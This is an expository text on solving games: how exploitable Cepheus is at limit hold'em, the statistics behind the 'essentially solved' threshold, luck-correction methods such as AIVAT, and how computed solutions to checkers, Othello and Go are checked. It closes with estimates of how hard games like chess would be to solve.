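Johanson and colleagues found similar contrasts among programs from different research groups and hobbyists. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 competition, had an exploitability of 300 mbb/g. Another entrant, PULPO, lost only 9 mbb/g to Rockhopper, but a best response to PULPO would win 399 mbb/g. Unlike the no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, these programs are still less exploitable than a player who always folds.

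Better solutions to an abstraction could also be easier to exploit in the real game. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on two of these smaller games and measured how exploitable its strategies were in the real game as it ran. Exploitability fell quickly at first, then rose slowly even though the strategies were still improving in the smaller games. The strategies were becoming fitted to details of the abstraction that don't exist in real poker.

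Match results are noisy as well as incomplete. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 games has an uncertainty of ±31 mbb/g, which is more than Cepheus wins from any program in the table. To reduce this uncertainty, they had Cepheus play a million deals against each program and used each deal twice, with the players swapping seats.

People who played Cepheus on its website lost more than the programs did. Over about 3.6 million games, Cepheus won an average of 170 mbb/g. Many of those players gave up quickly, so the team looked separately at the 821 who had played at least 500 games. They ranked these players on half of each person's games and measured results on the other half, so that lucky players would not distort the top group's results. Cepheus won 87 mbb/g from the best fifth, compared with the 50 mbb/g that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker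 opponent.

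## Setting the tolerance: what "essentially solved" certifies

A best response to Cepheus wins 0.986 mbb/g from it, so Cepheus is not an exact solution of limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues had to decide how small this loss must be to call the game "essentially weakly solved". They based the threshold on how much poker a person could play in a lifetime.

### Seventy years of poker

Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always using the best response to the strategy under test. That comes to 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

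The luck in a single hand is thousands of times larger than the edge she is playing for. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, is about 5 big blinds a hand. The team took this figure from *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008), which measured 5.1 to 5.4 in million-hand matches between programs. Luck partly cancels over many hands, so the standard deviation of the average result shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. Over the 61,320,000 hands played in the 70 years, it falls to 5/√61,320,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/g.

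Over so many hands, the average result follows a normal distribution, which falls 1.64 standard deviations or more below its mean one time in 20. The threshold is therefore

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb/g

If a strategy's exploitability is below this threshold, an opponent who plays perfectly against it has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after 70 years of play. The team rounded the threshold down to 1 mbb/g.

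Measured on average and with the players alternating seats, no opponent can win more than 0.986 mbb/g from Cepheus, however many hands they play and however noisy the game is. Counting a loss below 1 mbb/g as solved is a convention, and readers can reject it and still accept the measurement.

The measurement is an average over the two seats, so an opponent who always had the same seat might beat the game value by up to twice as much, or 1.972 mbb/g.

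### Being ahead and proving it

Bowling and colleagues count a game as essentially solved when 70 years of play is "unable to statistically differentiate it" from an exactly solved game at the 95% confidence level. Their calculation doesn't quite support that wording, because it gives the chance that a perfect opponent finishes behind. To show that she has an edge, she would have to finish so far ahead that luck is an unlikely explanation.

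Over a lifetime of 61 million hands, luck gives the player's winnings a standard deviation of about 39,000 big blinds. With no edge, she would finish more than about 64,000 ahead one time in 20, so she must win more than that to pass a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. Against Cepheus she expects to win about 60,000, so she needs only slightly better luck than average and passes in about 46% of lifetimes.

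The table gives the same calculation for other levels of exploitability. These are new calculations from the team's inputs, not figures they published.

| Exploitability (mbb/g) | Expected lifetime winnings (big blinds) | Chance that the perfect opponent finishes ahead | Chance that the test detects her edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 14,000 | 64% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 31,000 | 78% | 19% |
| 0.986 (Cepheus) | 60,000 | 94% | 46% |
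| 1.05 (threshold) | 64,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 2.1 | 129,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

"Unable to differentiate" is too strong for a strategy near the threshold, because the test detects the edge about half the time. For the test to miss the edge nine times out of ten, the exploitability has to be below about 0.23 mbb/g, less than a quarter of Cepheus's.

Bowling's wording in the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) is closer to the calculation. He says such players "cannot be certain they are actually winning", which is true because about 6% of them would be behind after 70 years. In the Press Herald, he says they still couldn't claim with statistical confidence to be better than the program, but about 46% of them could.

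Cepheus won an average of 170 mbb/g from visitors to its website. Someone who loses at that rate still finishes ahead about 17% of the time after four hours at 200 hands an hour, so the Christian Science Monitor's *How a computer program took the gambling out of poker* overstates the result when it tells readers that they are guaranteed to lose to Cepheus in an evening. An average visitor would win about 37% of 100-hand matches. Winning two out of five is therefore an ordinary result and doesn't show that Cepheus is beatable, as one reader claimed after doing so in a comment under Sean Carroll's blog post *A Simple Form of Poker “Essentially” Solved*.

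### What moves the threshold

Besides the confidence level, the threshold depends on how many hands the opponent plays and how much the result of each hand varies. Neither depends on how well the strategy plays.

| Assumption | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands | Threshold (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 | 61.3 million | 1.05 |
| All visitors to Cepheus's website together | 5 | 3.56 million | 4.3 |
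| A long match between programs | 5 | 10 billion | 0.08 |
| A noisier game | 20 | 61.3 million | 4.2 |
| Duplicate deals | about 1.9 | 61.3 million | 0.4 |

These calculations are also new, except for the first threshold. A human lifetime of play is a poor unit when programs play each other, because at a thousand hands a second they would play those 61 million hands in about 17 hours. If the tolerance were set for 10 billion hands, Cepheus's exploitability would be about 12 times the threshold.

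The noisier game is realistic, because players in no-limit hold'em can bet all their chips at once, which makes results vary much more. In DeepStack's match against professionals, described below, the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds a game. Noise makes a loss harder to prove but doesn't reduce it. With a standard deviation of 20 big blinds, a strategy could lose 4.2 mbb/g to a perfect opponent and still count as an essential solution, even though that opponent would expect to win about 257,000 big blinds in a lifetime.

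The players could even add the noise themselves by flipping a fair coin for 180 big blinds after every hand of limit hold'em. The coin favours neither player, so every strategy would be just as exploitable as before. But the threshold would rise to about 38 mbb/g, and the 2012 program CFR-BR, with an exploitability of 37.1 mbb/g, would count as an essential solution of the new game.

Duplicate play, in which each deal is played twice with the seats swapped, lowers the threshold by cancelling much of the luck of the cards. In Cepheus's matches against older programs, it made the intervals that Bowling and colleagues report about 2.6 times narrower than ordinary play would have. If it reduced the noise as much for Cepheus's perfect opponent, the test would detect her edge in about 99% of lifetimes. It might help her less, since she plays differently from those programs.

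### Taking the luck out of a result

Analysts can also remove luck after the match, by calculation. Their methods belong to a general statistical technique called control variates, which Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, explain for games. Let v be what a player won and w a measure of how lucky the player was, with a known average ω. The analyst replaces v with

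v − c × (w − ω)

for some fixed number c. The subtracted term is zero on average, so the adjusted results have the same average as the real ones. With the best choice of c, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls to 1 − r² times its original size, where r is the correlation between luck and winnings. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and the analyst then needs only 19% as many hands for the same precision.

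Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always passes at first. If her opponent then bets, she calls with the king, calls a third of the time with the queen, and folds the jack. An opponent who plays a best response wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per game, but he can win more in a single game. If he bets with the king and she calls with the queen, he wins 2 chips.

He was lucky twice. First, he got the better hand. With these cards he wins 2 chips a third of the time and 1 chip otherwise, an average of 4/3, so the deal was worth 4/3 − 1/18 = 23/18 more to him than an average one. Second, she called, which gave him 2 chips instead of the average 4/3, a gain of 2/3. The adjusted result is

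2 − 23/18 − 2/3 = 1/18

If she had folded, he would have won 1 chip. The deal would have been just as lucky, but her choice would have lowered his average winnings by 1/3, so his adjusted result, 1 − 23/18 + 1/3, would also be 1/18. One hand is therefore enough to find his average winnings. This works perfectly only because we know the average value of every situation. With rough guesses instead, the adjusted results would vary more, but their average over many hands would still be correct.

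Billings and Kan introduced DIVAT, which compares the betting in a completed poker hand with a realistic baseline, using all the players' cards. In *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, White and Bowling replaced the expert's baseline with values that a program learns from past hands. Their method, MIVAT, corrects for luck in the cards but not for the players' own random choices.

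Bowling and colleagues' 2008 method relies on the players' cards being hidden. An analyst who knows a player's strategy can also count the results she would have had with other private cards, because her opponent can't see her cards and would have acted the same way. The analyst weights each possible hand by how likely she was to bet as she did with it. A second adjustment counts the times she could have folded earlier.

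In the 2008 tests at limit hold'em, considering all of one player's possible hands reduced the standard deviation from 5.1 to 4.2 big blinds, and DIVAT reduced it to 1.9. Combining the two, with a simpler form of DIVAT, reduced it to between 1.7 and 1.8. The same paper was therefore the source of both the 5 big blinds in the definition of "essentially solved" and a way to reduce that figure by two thirds. This method, available seven years before Cepheus was announced, would have put the threshold below 0.4 mbb/g.

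In *AIVAT* (2018), Burch, Schmid and colleagues combine corrections for the cards, for the random choices of a player whose strategy is known, and for the hands that player might have held. They tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a six-card research game. When two copies of a near-equilibrium strategy played each other and the analyst knew the strategy of only one, the standard deviation fell by 99.8%. It fell by only 75% against an opponent who called or raised at random, because the method's estimates of each situation assumed near-equilibrium play on both sides.

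An earlier version of *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports reducing the standard deviation in no-limit hold'em from about 13 big blinds to 4 with estimates from a very simplified game. The final version analyses 44,852 games between DeepStack, a no-limit program, and 33 professionals. DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb/g without the AIVAT correction and 486 ± 40 with it. Burch and colleagues say that AIVAT would need 44 times fewer games to reach the same conclusion, although the two intervals imply a factor of about 30.

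The difference is clearest for individual players. By a simple count of the chips, DeepStack lost 87 ± 753 mbb/g to Dmitry Lesnoy, but AIVAT estimates that DeepStack was the better player by 411 ± 138 mbb/g. AIVAT put DeepStack ahead of all 11 players who finished their 3,000 games, with a statistically significant margin over 10 of them.

Cepheus's strategy is fully known, so analysts could use AIVAT to study its matches. Burch and colleagues did not test AIVAT on limit hold'em, but if it cut the standard deviation there by 75%, the threshold would be about 0.26 mbb/g. A 99% cut would lower the threshold to about 0.01 mbb/g.

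Analysts have to choose the estimated values before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm showed why with 10,000 published hands from Pluribus, a six-player poker program. When they adjusted the estimates afterward to make the results as consistent as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they could "prove" from the same hands that any given player was winning or losing.

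Kim and Sandholm also give less weight to hands for which the estimates are uncertain. They report that this reduces the number of hands needed by 43% compared with their own unweighted method, which was less precise than counting chips. Compared with counting chips, the reduction is about 27%.

Someone who has the strategy itself does not need statistics to tell it from an exact solution. The best-response calculation showed that Cepheus was not an exact solution, and it required no hands of play. The lifetime standard therefore describes what an opponent could learn from results alone.

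### Why the definition is still reasonable

One reader of Carroll's post objected that "essentially" solved means "not in fact solved". That is correct under Allis's definition, because a weak solution has to achieve the game value itself. But the reader wrongly concluded that the team had only built a program that beats most real players. The bound on Cepheus applies to every possible opponent, including one who knows its entire strategy.

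Bowling and colleagues defend the approximation because poker values are real numbers. A poker strategy can fall short of the game value by a tiny amount, which is impossible in checkers, where every game is a win, loss or draw. Linear programming would give an exact solution, but limit hold'em is too large for it, and CFR+ generally stops with some error left.

The team also published the exact figure, 0.986 mbb/g, so readers can set their own tolerance. At 200 hands an hour, the best possible opponent earns about a fifth of a big blind an hour from Cepheus, about a fiftieth of what professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker player. That is negligible for someone deciding whether to play Cepheus for money, but a mathematician who wants the exact value of the game still knows it only to within an interval 2 mbb/g wide.

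The imagined opponent is also much stronger than any person. She knows the exact probability of every action Cepheus might take and the best reply to all of them. A real player would have to discover Cepheus's mistakes by playing it and could lose money in the meantime, as even the best group of regular players on the website did.

### Outside the guarantee

As the matches against older programs showed, the bound doesn't guarantee large winnings against weak players. Cepheus never changes its strategy to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

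The strategy also doesn't have to play well after an opponent's mistake. Suppose an opponent makes a bet that costs him 3 big blinds on average against correct play. Even an exact equilibrium strategy can give back up to 3 big blinds through poor play later in the hand, because he still gains nothing by making the bet. For the same reason, a weak solution of checkers can settle for a draw after an opponent's blunder. CFR+ can contribute to the problem because, as it learns, it gives little weight to situations that a sensible opponent avoids.

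The guarantee also covers only the game the team solved. Higher stakes multiply the possible loss but don't change the strategy. The bound no longer applies if the rules allow an extra raise or a choice of bet sizes. It also doesn't account for the fees that card rooms usually take from each pot. A player who breaks even before fees can still lose money.

A tournament player aims to win all the opponent's chips, which is not always the same as maximising average winnings per hand. Burch and colleagues analysed 28 such matches between DeepStack and human players. Each side won 14, and the researchers used AIVAT to estimate DeepStack's chance of winning a match at 59%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. This is good evidence about those matches, but it sets no limit on how often a better opponent could win.

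With three players, there may be no strategy that guarantees an equal share. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. The rules treat all three alike, so an equal share would be zero. But if two players know how often the third chooses each side, they can both choose the side she chooses less often. She then differs from them at least half the time and loses at least one chip a game on average, however she mixes her choices.

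## Checking that a computed solution is right

Nobody can check a large computed solution by reading it. The checkers proof contains millions of positions, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) relied on 1.5 billion searches to show that perfect play in Othello ends in a draw. A single wrong result might not change the value of the game, but it could still make the strategy exploitable, because an opponent who knew about the mistake could steer the game towards it.

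### Wrong rules and faulty programs

A program may solve a slightly different game from the one people play. Go players usually agree on which stones are dead when play stops, but a solver needs an exact rule. The 2003 version of MIGOS, the solver for small Go boards, removed every stone with a single liberty before counting. The 2009 version removed such stones only if the opponent had none. Van der Werf and Winands reran the solver with other settings whenever they suspected a detail like this might affect the value of a board.

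When two solvers disagree, researchers can change one rule at a time to find the cause. Kharma and Schintke did this for the 4×7 Go board, where Black's 28-point win under the rules of the solver MIGOS shrinks to 12 points under superko. When they added MIGOS's treatment of single-liberty stones to their scoring, Black still could not win all 28 points, so that rule alone does not explain the difference.

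Errors in the search program are harder to notice, since a false proof looks like a true one. One test is to solve the same positions with a second program that is slower but takes fewer shortcuts. Kharma and Schintke did this for 10,808 positions on small boards and 28,033 on larger ones, including boards whose values they were announcing. They also tested 31,622 positions with the winning margin set exactly at the threshold where one of their shortcut rules assigns a win, so that even a small error in the rule would show. The two programs gave the same result for every position. But the slower program has to finish, so these tests provide less evidence about positions near the start of a game on a large board.

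Some errors appear only after an unusual sequence of searches. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) gives an example from a search method published in 1986. The method looks a fixed number of ply ahead, estimates who is winning there, and stores the results for later use. In the example, a position is worth 1 if the program looks two ply ahead and 4 if it searches the whole tree. An earlier, deeper search has stored a lower bound of 3 for the position. When the program later searches the position two ply deep, it uses this bound to skip a move and returns 2, which matches neither value.

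Wesselink and colleagues found the example when they tried to prove the method correct and could not complete one step. They leave open whether the method is wrong or their standard of correctness is too strict. A search that always continues to the end of the game avoids this problem, because every stored bound then refers to the same true value.

### Hash collisions

Solvers save time by storing results and reusing them. To save memory, many identify each position by a number computed from it, called a hash. If two positions have the same hash, the program may use the result of one for the other.

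With M positions there are about M²/2 pairs. If there are N possible hashes and they behave like random numbers, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the expected number of collisions is about M²/2N. When this is far below 1, it is also roughly the probability of having any collision at all. Van der Werf and Winands worked it out for a search of 5 × 10^11 different positions with hashes of 88 binary digits, which allow about 3.1 × 10^26 values:

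(5 × 10^11)² / (2 × 3.1 × 10^26) ≈ 4 × 10^-4

That is one chance in 2,500, which they considered acceptable. With 64 binary digits, the same formula gives about 6,800 collisions.

MIGOS can also detect collisions by storing a good move with each result and checking that the move is legal before using it. Frequent collisions would soon produce illegal moves, and none appeared in the logs. A single collision could still go undetected, because the move might be legal in both positions.

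The formula fails if the hashes are not effectively random. Under superko, a solver has to identify the whole set of earlier boards. An obvious way is to combine their hashes with XOR, but this causes collisions however long the hashes are, because XOR cancels anything that occurs twice. Each board's hash is itself an XOR of one number for each stone, so two boards that differ by a single stone combine to give just that stone's number, and so do any other two boards that differ by the same stone. Kharma and Schintke avoid these collisions by scrambling each board's hash before combining it with the others. Their program needs no such estimate for the positions themselves, because every position on boards of up to 30 points has its own number.

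### Hardware faults and lost data

Computers occasionally make errors even when the program is right. Kharma and Schintke cite a study of Google's computers in which 1.3% of machines each year had a memory error that the hardware detected but couldn't correct. These errors stop the machine, so they don't produce a false result. Undetected errors are rarer, but other studies found that a few processor cores per several thousand machines calculate wrongly without reporting a fault.

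Data can also get corrupted when it is sent between machines, or when two parts of a program write to the same place in memory at once. The checkers team expected transmission errors from the start, so they verified every result they received and ran consistency checks. Kharma and Schintke store each result with a second hash that depends on the rest of the entry. If two results get mixed together, the second hash almost certainly won't match, and the program ignores the entry. Their program rejected up to 552 entries in a run for this reason or because of a collision.

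They also tested how often such errors would change the final answer if they went undetected. Over about 23,000 solves, they deliberately made the solver accept 90,883 wrong results. Of these, 62,260 imitated a hash collision, and none changed the final answer. The other 28,623 reversed the winner of a stored result, and one changed the final answer.

### Rounding in poker

Poker results are fractions, so rounding errors can add up. The claim that Cepheus is nearly unexploitable depends on a best-response calculation, and Bowling and colleagues report the result, 0.986 mbb/g, without a margin for rounding. The size of the possible error depends on how the program stores its numbers. A player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a game of limit hold'em, and by a rough count each possible outcome goes through about 25,000 additions before the final average. In the worst case, the total error would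 be no more than a millionth of a mbb/g with ordinary 64-bit numbers but could reach tens of mbb/g with 32-bit numbers, although most of the errors would cancel in practice.

A programming mistake could do more harm than rounding, but simple tests can help find one. A player who always folds loses half a big blind as dealer and a whole one in the other seat, so a correct program must calculate an average loss, and therefore an exploitability, of 750 mbb/g. A best response to a player must also win at least as much against that player as any real opponent does. The calculations passed this test for all the older programs that played Cepheus, since each program lost more to its calculated best response than to Cepheus.

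### Would one wrong position matter?

The checkers team argued that their result would probably survive a mistake in the proof. If a position 40 ply from the start had the wrong value, the error would change the value of the game only if it also changed the value of every position on the path back to the start. They considered the chance of this vanishingly small.

The chance that a false result changes the computed value of the game depends on how often the players have alternatives. Suppose a lost position is wrongly recorded as at least a draw for Black, and Black has 20 turns before reaching it. If at any of those turns Black has another move that holds the draw, the value of the game is still a draw. If the chance of such a move is 50% at each turn, the probability that Black never has one is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If the chance is 10%, the probability is 0.9^20, or about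 12%. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so at many turns a player has no alternative.

The strategy may fail even if the computed value of the game is correct. The program follows the moves in the stored proof, so an opponent who knew about the false draw could lead it into the lost position and win. The team's argument is therefore much better evidence for the game's value than for the claim that the player cannot be exploited.

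The argument also depends on errors being isolated. If a bug gives the wrong value to every position of a certain type, Black's alternatives may lead to positions of the same type, so their values may all be wrong. Repeating the computation with the same program would reproduce the bug. Kharma and Schintke's experiment has the same limit because the faults they inserted were random.

The best protection against a systematic error is a separate program written by someone else. Trice and Dodgen computed their own checkers database for up to seven pieces, and Gilbert has one for up to ten pieces, with at most five per side. Positions with seven pieces or fewer make up only about a thousandth of the team's database, so checking most of it requires a larger database such as Gilbert's. The team checked the forward search by comparing its main lines of play with human analysis, and found mistakes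 only in the human analysis. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole forward search.

### The Othello solution

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc in a straight line between it and another disc of the same colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. The game starts with four discs and 60 empty squares. Takizawa, who works at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, used an existing program called Edax for most of the computation. He worked in stages:

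1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as the same and leaving out positions where the player to move had to pass. Edax spent ten seconds estimating the score of each, and longer on those that looked close to a draw.
2. He chose 2,587 of these positions so that, if the predictions for all of them were right, the starting position had to be a draw. Where the player to move seemed to be winning, the selection followed only the best move. Otherwise it covered every legal move.
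3. For each of the 2,587, his program looked 14 moves further ahead and listed positions with 36 empty squares whose predicted values would settle the matter. Edax then searched these to the end of the game. If a result differed from the prediction, the program made a new list that took it into account. It repeated this until no unproven position remained.

In *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article for the Information Processing Society of Japan, Yamana (2024) suggests why Takizawa divided the game this way. Othello programs can search the last 36 moves exactly, though slowly, and they can predict the result very accurately after the first ten moves. Their predictions are less reliable for the 14 moves in between, so Takizawa had to keep correcting them.

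Edax searched 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, examining about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take one 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. Much of the work went into positions that looked clearly won or lost. He could not skip them, because even a lopsided predicted score does not prove who wins. He was also unsure at first that the game was a draw, so he ran many searches with slightly wider score limits than necessary to avoid repeating them if one side turned out to win by two discs.

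The resulting player looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to search for the rest. Some of these searches take a long time, and Takizawa describes the result as only just meeting the standard for a weak solution.

### What reviewers said about it

People on a computer chess forum discussed Takizawa's change to Edax in *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a thread started by the user ernest in 2023. Takizawa's paper mentions disabling "aspiration search", which searches with narrow limits around the expected score. John Kominek worried that the description didn't make clear whether Edax could still skip moves without proof. Skipping moves that way would invalidate the whole result.

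Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that aspiration search doesn't skip moves in that way. Edax has another technique that does, but turns it off for the final search that solves a position. Delorme then read and approved Takizawa's code. The change affects only the shallow searches that Edax runs first to decide which moves to try early. Delorme had also tested the endgame solver on thousands of positions from real games and was "pretty sure" it was correct.

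Delorme's tests were not an independent check, because the solver is his own, though he knows it better than anyone. They also used positions from real games, while a proof has to cover bad moves that nobody plays. Takizawa suspects that Edax misjudges the positions that follow such moves, although that should only slow down the search.

Takizawa ran most of the computation on machines with error-correcting memory. He acknowledges that faults can't be ruled out, but thinks one is extremely unlikely to overturn the draw. The checkers team made much the same argument, and it has the same limits here. Othello experts had long expected a draw, but this adds little confidence in the result because people look less hard for mistakes in a result they expected.

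Yamana noted in late 2023 that the paper had been neither peer-reviewed nor reproduced. No journal version or independent reproduction appears to have followed. But Takizawa has published the modified version of Edax, his other programs and the raw results, so anyone can recheck part of the work. A search of one position with 36 empty squares averages about half a minute on a 3 GHz core. When Takizawa predicted a lopsided score, he ran Edax on a single core, which makes it examine the same number of positions every time. Anyone who repeats one of these searches can therefore compare that number as well as the result.

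Someone with a single core could recheck 30,000 randomly chosen results in about ten days. If they were all right, that person could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000. That would still allow for up to 150,000 wrong results among the 1.5 billion. Sampling can catch a widespread fault, but it can't prove that no fault exists. To catch a bug in Edax itself, they would also have to use a different program.

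### How much work a stranger has to do

Takizawa returns to this problem in *Semi-Strongly solved*, which is about a smaller version of Othello. He distinguishes what a player needs to choose moves from what an outsider needs to check them. To help outsiders check the moves, researchers can publish a fuller set of stored results, a log of the proof, or a program that recomputes the missing parts.

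A complete stored proof is the easiest of these to check. The checking program needs only the rules of the game to confirm that the proof answers every legal reply and that the result at the end of each line is correct. It doesn't have to search for good moves, so it can be short and simple. The difficulty is storage. A complete checkers proof would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the team stored only the upper part. In Killall-Go, the 7×7 game in which Black must capture everything, the researchers who solved openings did publish their solution trees, according to Kharma and Schintke.

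| What is available | Example | Work needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A table of values and a few lines of play | MIGOS's Go boards | solve each board again; 4×7 took MIGOS 10.6 days |
| The solver and the exact commands | Kharma and Schintke's Go boards | from seconds to 28 hours per proof on a 192-thread machine |
| Results for separate positions, and the solver | Othello | half a minute per position on average, about 1,300 years on one core for all |
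| The upper part of a proof, completed by a solver | checkers | about two minutes for each line that continues beyond the stored part |

After finishing the checkers proof, the team removed everything unnecessary, which left about 3.3 million positions in the stored part. Even if each needed a two-minute search, 50 computers like the team's could recheck them all in about three months. Anyone outside the team would first need a copy of the proof, because the online viewer is disabled.

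Kharma and Schintke's proofs can't be checked without repeating the search. Because of superko, a stored proof would have to record which earlier boards each part depends on, and they call finding a practical format for this an open problem. Repeating their work is at least fairly quick. On their machine, proving the 5×5 result takes about a minute and a half, and rerunning the analysis of where the published 4×7 line goes wrong takes under 20 seconds.

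### Proofs checked by machine

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone who trusts the small part that does the checking doesn't have to trust the person or program that produced the proof. Researchers have used proof assistants for several games, all much easier to solve than checkers or Othello.

An early example is the chess ending with king and rook against a lone king. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes a winning strategy and a proof, in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant, that the strategy works under the formal rules of chess. The researchers had also checked parts of the argument with an ordinary C program, but in C they could not state the main theorem or combine the parts into a proof of it. They could export the verified strategy from Isabelle/HOL as a working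 program.

*The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) studies a game in which two players take turns claiming cells of a grid and the first player wins by completing a square. On the 5×5 board, the proof assistant Lean checks her strategy against every possible reply. That would take too long on boards from 6×6 to 17×17, so the checker follows all the opponent's possible first two replies and after that only replies that block a threat. A separate proof, also checked in Lean, shows that this is enough, because she wins at once if her opponent leaves a threat unblocked. On the 17×17 board, the opponent has 288 possible first replies and 286 second ones, or 82,368 pairs. The researchers used other programs to look for the strategy, but the proof relies only on Lean.

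In some games, a general argument can replace the search. *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026) studies a game where the winner needs a set of marked cells with exactly one in each row and column. The researchers wrote the formal proof of their main theorem with help from an AI system called Aristotle, and Lean then checked it. If Aristotle had introduced a false step, Lean would have rejected the proof.

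Exact arithmetic can also remove the rounding problem from equilibrium calculations. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) analyses a competitive trading card game using a table of win rates. A Python program computes a candidate equilibrium, and Lean checks it using exact fractions. The check is much easier than the search, because it only needs to confirm that no single alternative does better against the proposed strategy. It proves that the strategies are in equilibrium for that table, but not that the win rates describe the real game.

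Lean can prove that a strategy wins a game as someone has defined it, but a person still has to read the definition and check that it matches the game people play. The definition is much shorter to read than a whole solver.

For a game as large as Othello, verifying the search program may be more practical than verifying a stored proof. Wesselink and colleagues verified more than 15 search methods with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The hardest, a method described on Wikipedia, took about 850 lines, which Dafny checks in four seconds. This method returns the expected value, 1, in the two-ply example above because it uses a stored bound only when the bound settles the search of that position at once. Wesselink and colleagues also cite work by Tobias Nipkow and colleagues using Isabelle to verify a program that searches to the end of the game and reuses stored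 results. Edax solves Othello positions with the same kind of search. A verified program could in principle repeat Takizawa's 1.5 billion searches, but it would have to be nearly as fast as Edax to finish with similar resources.

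## Estimating whether a game can be solved

Takizawa's proof for Othello took the equivalent of about 1,300 years on one processor core. Chess would take far longer. One can roughly estimate how much longer from the number of positions, the number of choices at each turn and the speed of the computer, but such estimates are often wrong by several powers of ten.

### Counting positions

The table lists the number of positions in seven games. For poker it counts states of the game, including both players' private cards.

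| Game | Positions or states | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | strongly |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10^17 | essentially weakly |
| Checkers | 5.0 × 10^20 | weakly |
| Othello | about 10^28 | weakly, but not independently reproduced |
| Chess | about 5 × 10^44 | no |
| No-limit hold'em | 6.3 × 10^164 | no |
| 19×19 Go | 2.1 × 10^170 | no |

Edelkamp and Kissmann counted the Connect Four positions, and the checkers team counted every arrangement of up to 24 pieces. Bowling and colleagues give the figure for limit hold'em. The Othello figure is Allis's estimate, which Takizawa repeats. Tromp estimated the number of chess positions by random sampling and published an exact count for Go in 2016. In 2013, Michael Johanson counted the states of the competition version of no-limit hold'em, in which both players start each hand with 200 big blinds.

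The number of positions is only a first guide to how hard a game is to solve. Qubic, or four-in-a-row in a cube, has about 10^30 positions, more than Othello, but *Solving Konane Using Proof-Number Search and Extensions* (Siefke, 2025) dates Qubic's solution to 1980, long before checkers was solved. Limit hold'em has about 1,600 times fewer states than checkers but was solved eight years after it. Among small Go boards, 3×8 has one point fewer than 5×5, but van der Werf and Winands needed 120 billion visits to positions to solve it, compared with 603 million for 5×5.

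### How large a proof would be

In the best case, the size of a proof is about the square root of the number of ways to play the game. The checkers team based its estimate on a simplified game in which players choose among eight moves on 47 ply and must capture on the other 23. That gives 8^47 ways to play, and the square root is 8^23.5, or about 1.7 × 10^21.

That is more than three times the number of checkers positions that exist. The formula counts every way to play separately, even though many of them lead to the same position. In Connect Four, the first eight ply can be played in more than five million ways, but Böck counted only 184,275 positions after them. A program that stores its results can avoid much of this repetition.

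The actual checkers search covered only about 10^14 positions, and the endgame database accounts for most of the difference. In the team's simplified game, 23 captures reduce the board from 24 pieces to one. The search can stop after 14 captures, when ten pieces are left. If the free choices are evenly spread, about 29 of the 47 come before that point. The square root of 8^29 is about 10^13, within a factor of ten of the actual figure. The program did not always try the best move first, which made the search larger, but it could reuse earlier results, which made it smaller.

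Researchers have also published both an estimate and the size of a proof for Lines of Action, a game that players win by joining all their pieces into one connected group. Winands (2008) proved in *6 × 6 LOA Is Solved* that the first player wins on a 6×6 board.

| Game | Positions | Square root of the ways to play | Positions searched for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 Lines of Action | 10^13 | 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^11 |
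| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 10^14 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^29 | 1.5 × 10^18 |

In all three games, the square root of the number of ways to play is larger than the number of positions, so it greatly overestimates the search needed to solve the game. The square root of the number of positions underestimates it. The actual searches were larger than this second estimate by a factor of about 70,000 for Lines of Action, 4,500 for checkers and 15,000 for Othello.

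If chess had a similar ratio of 10,000, a proof would take about 2 × 10^26 positions. At the speed of the Othello computation, a million processor cores would need around 200,000 years. The true figure could easily be a thousand times higher or lower, because the ratio is based on only three games and no theory predicts it. For 19×19 Go, the same calculation gives about 10^89 positions, so many that a thousandfold error would make no practical difference.

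### What made the solved games manageable

Forced captures made checkers easier to solve because they leave players without a choice at many turns and bring the game down to ten pieces, at which point the result can be looked up in the database. If the 23 captures in the simplified game had also been free choices among eight moves, the best-case proof would have been about 24 billion times larger.

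Endgame databases are much less useful in games that end with a crowded board. Each player starts 6×6 Lines of Action with eight pieces, and Winands found that on average 11 of the 16 remain at the end. He therefore used proof-number search without a database.

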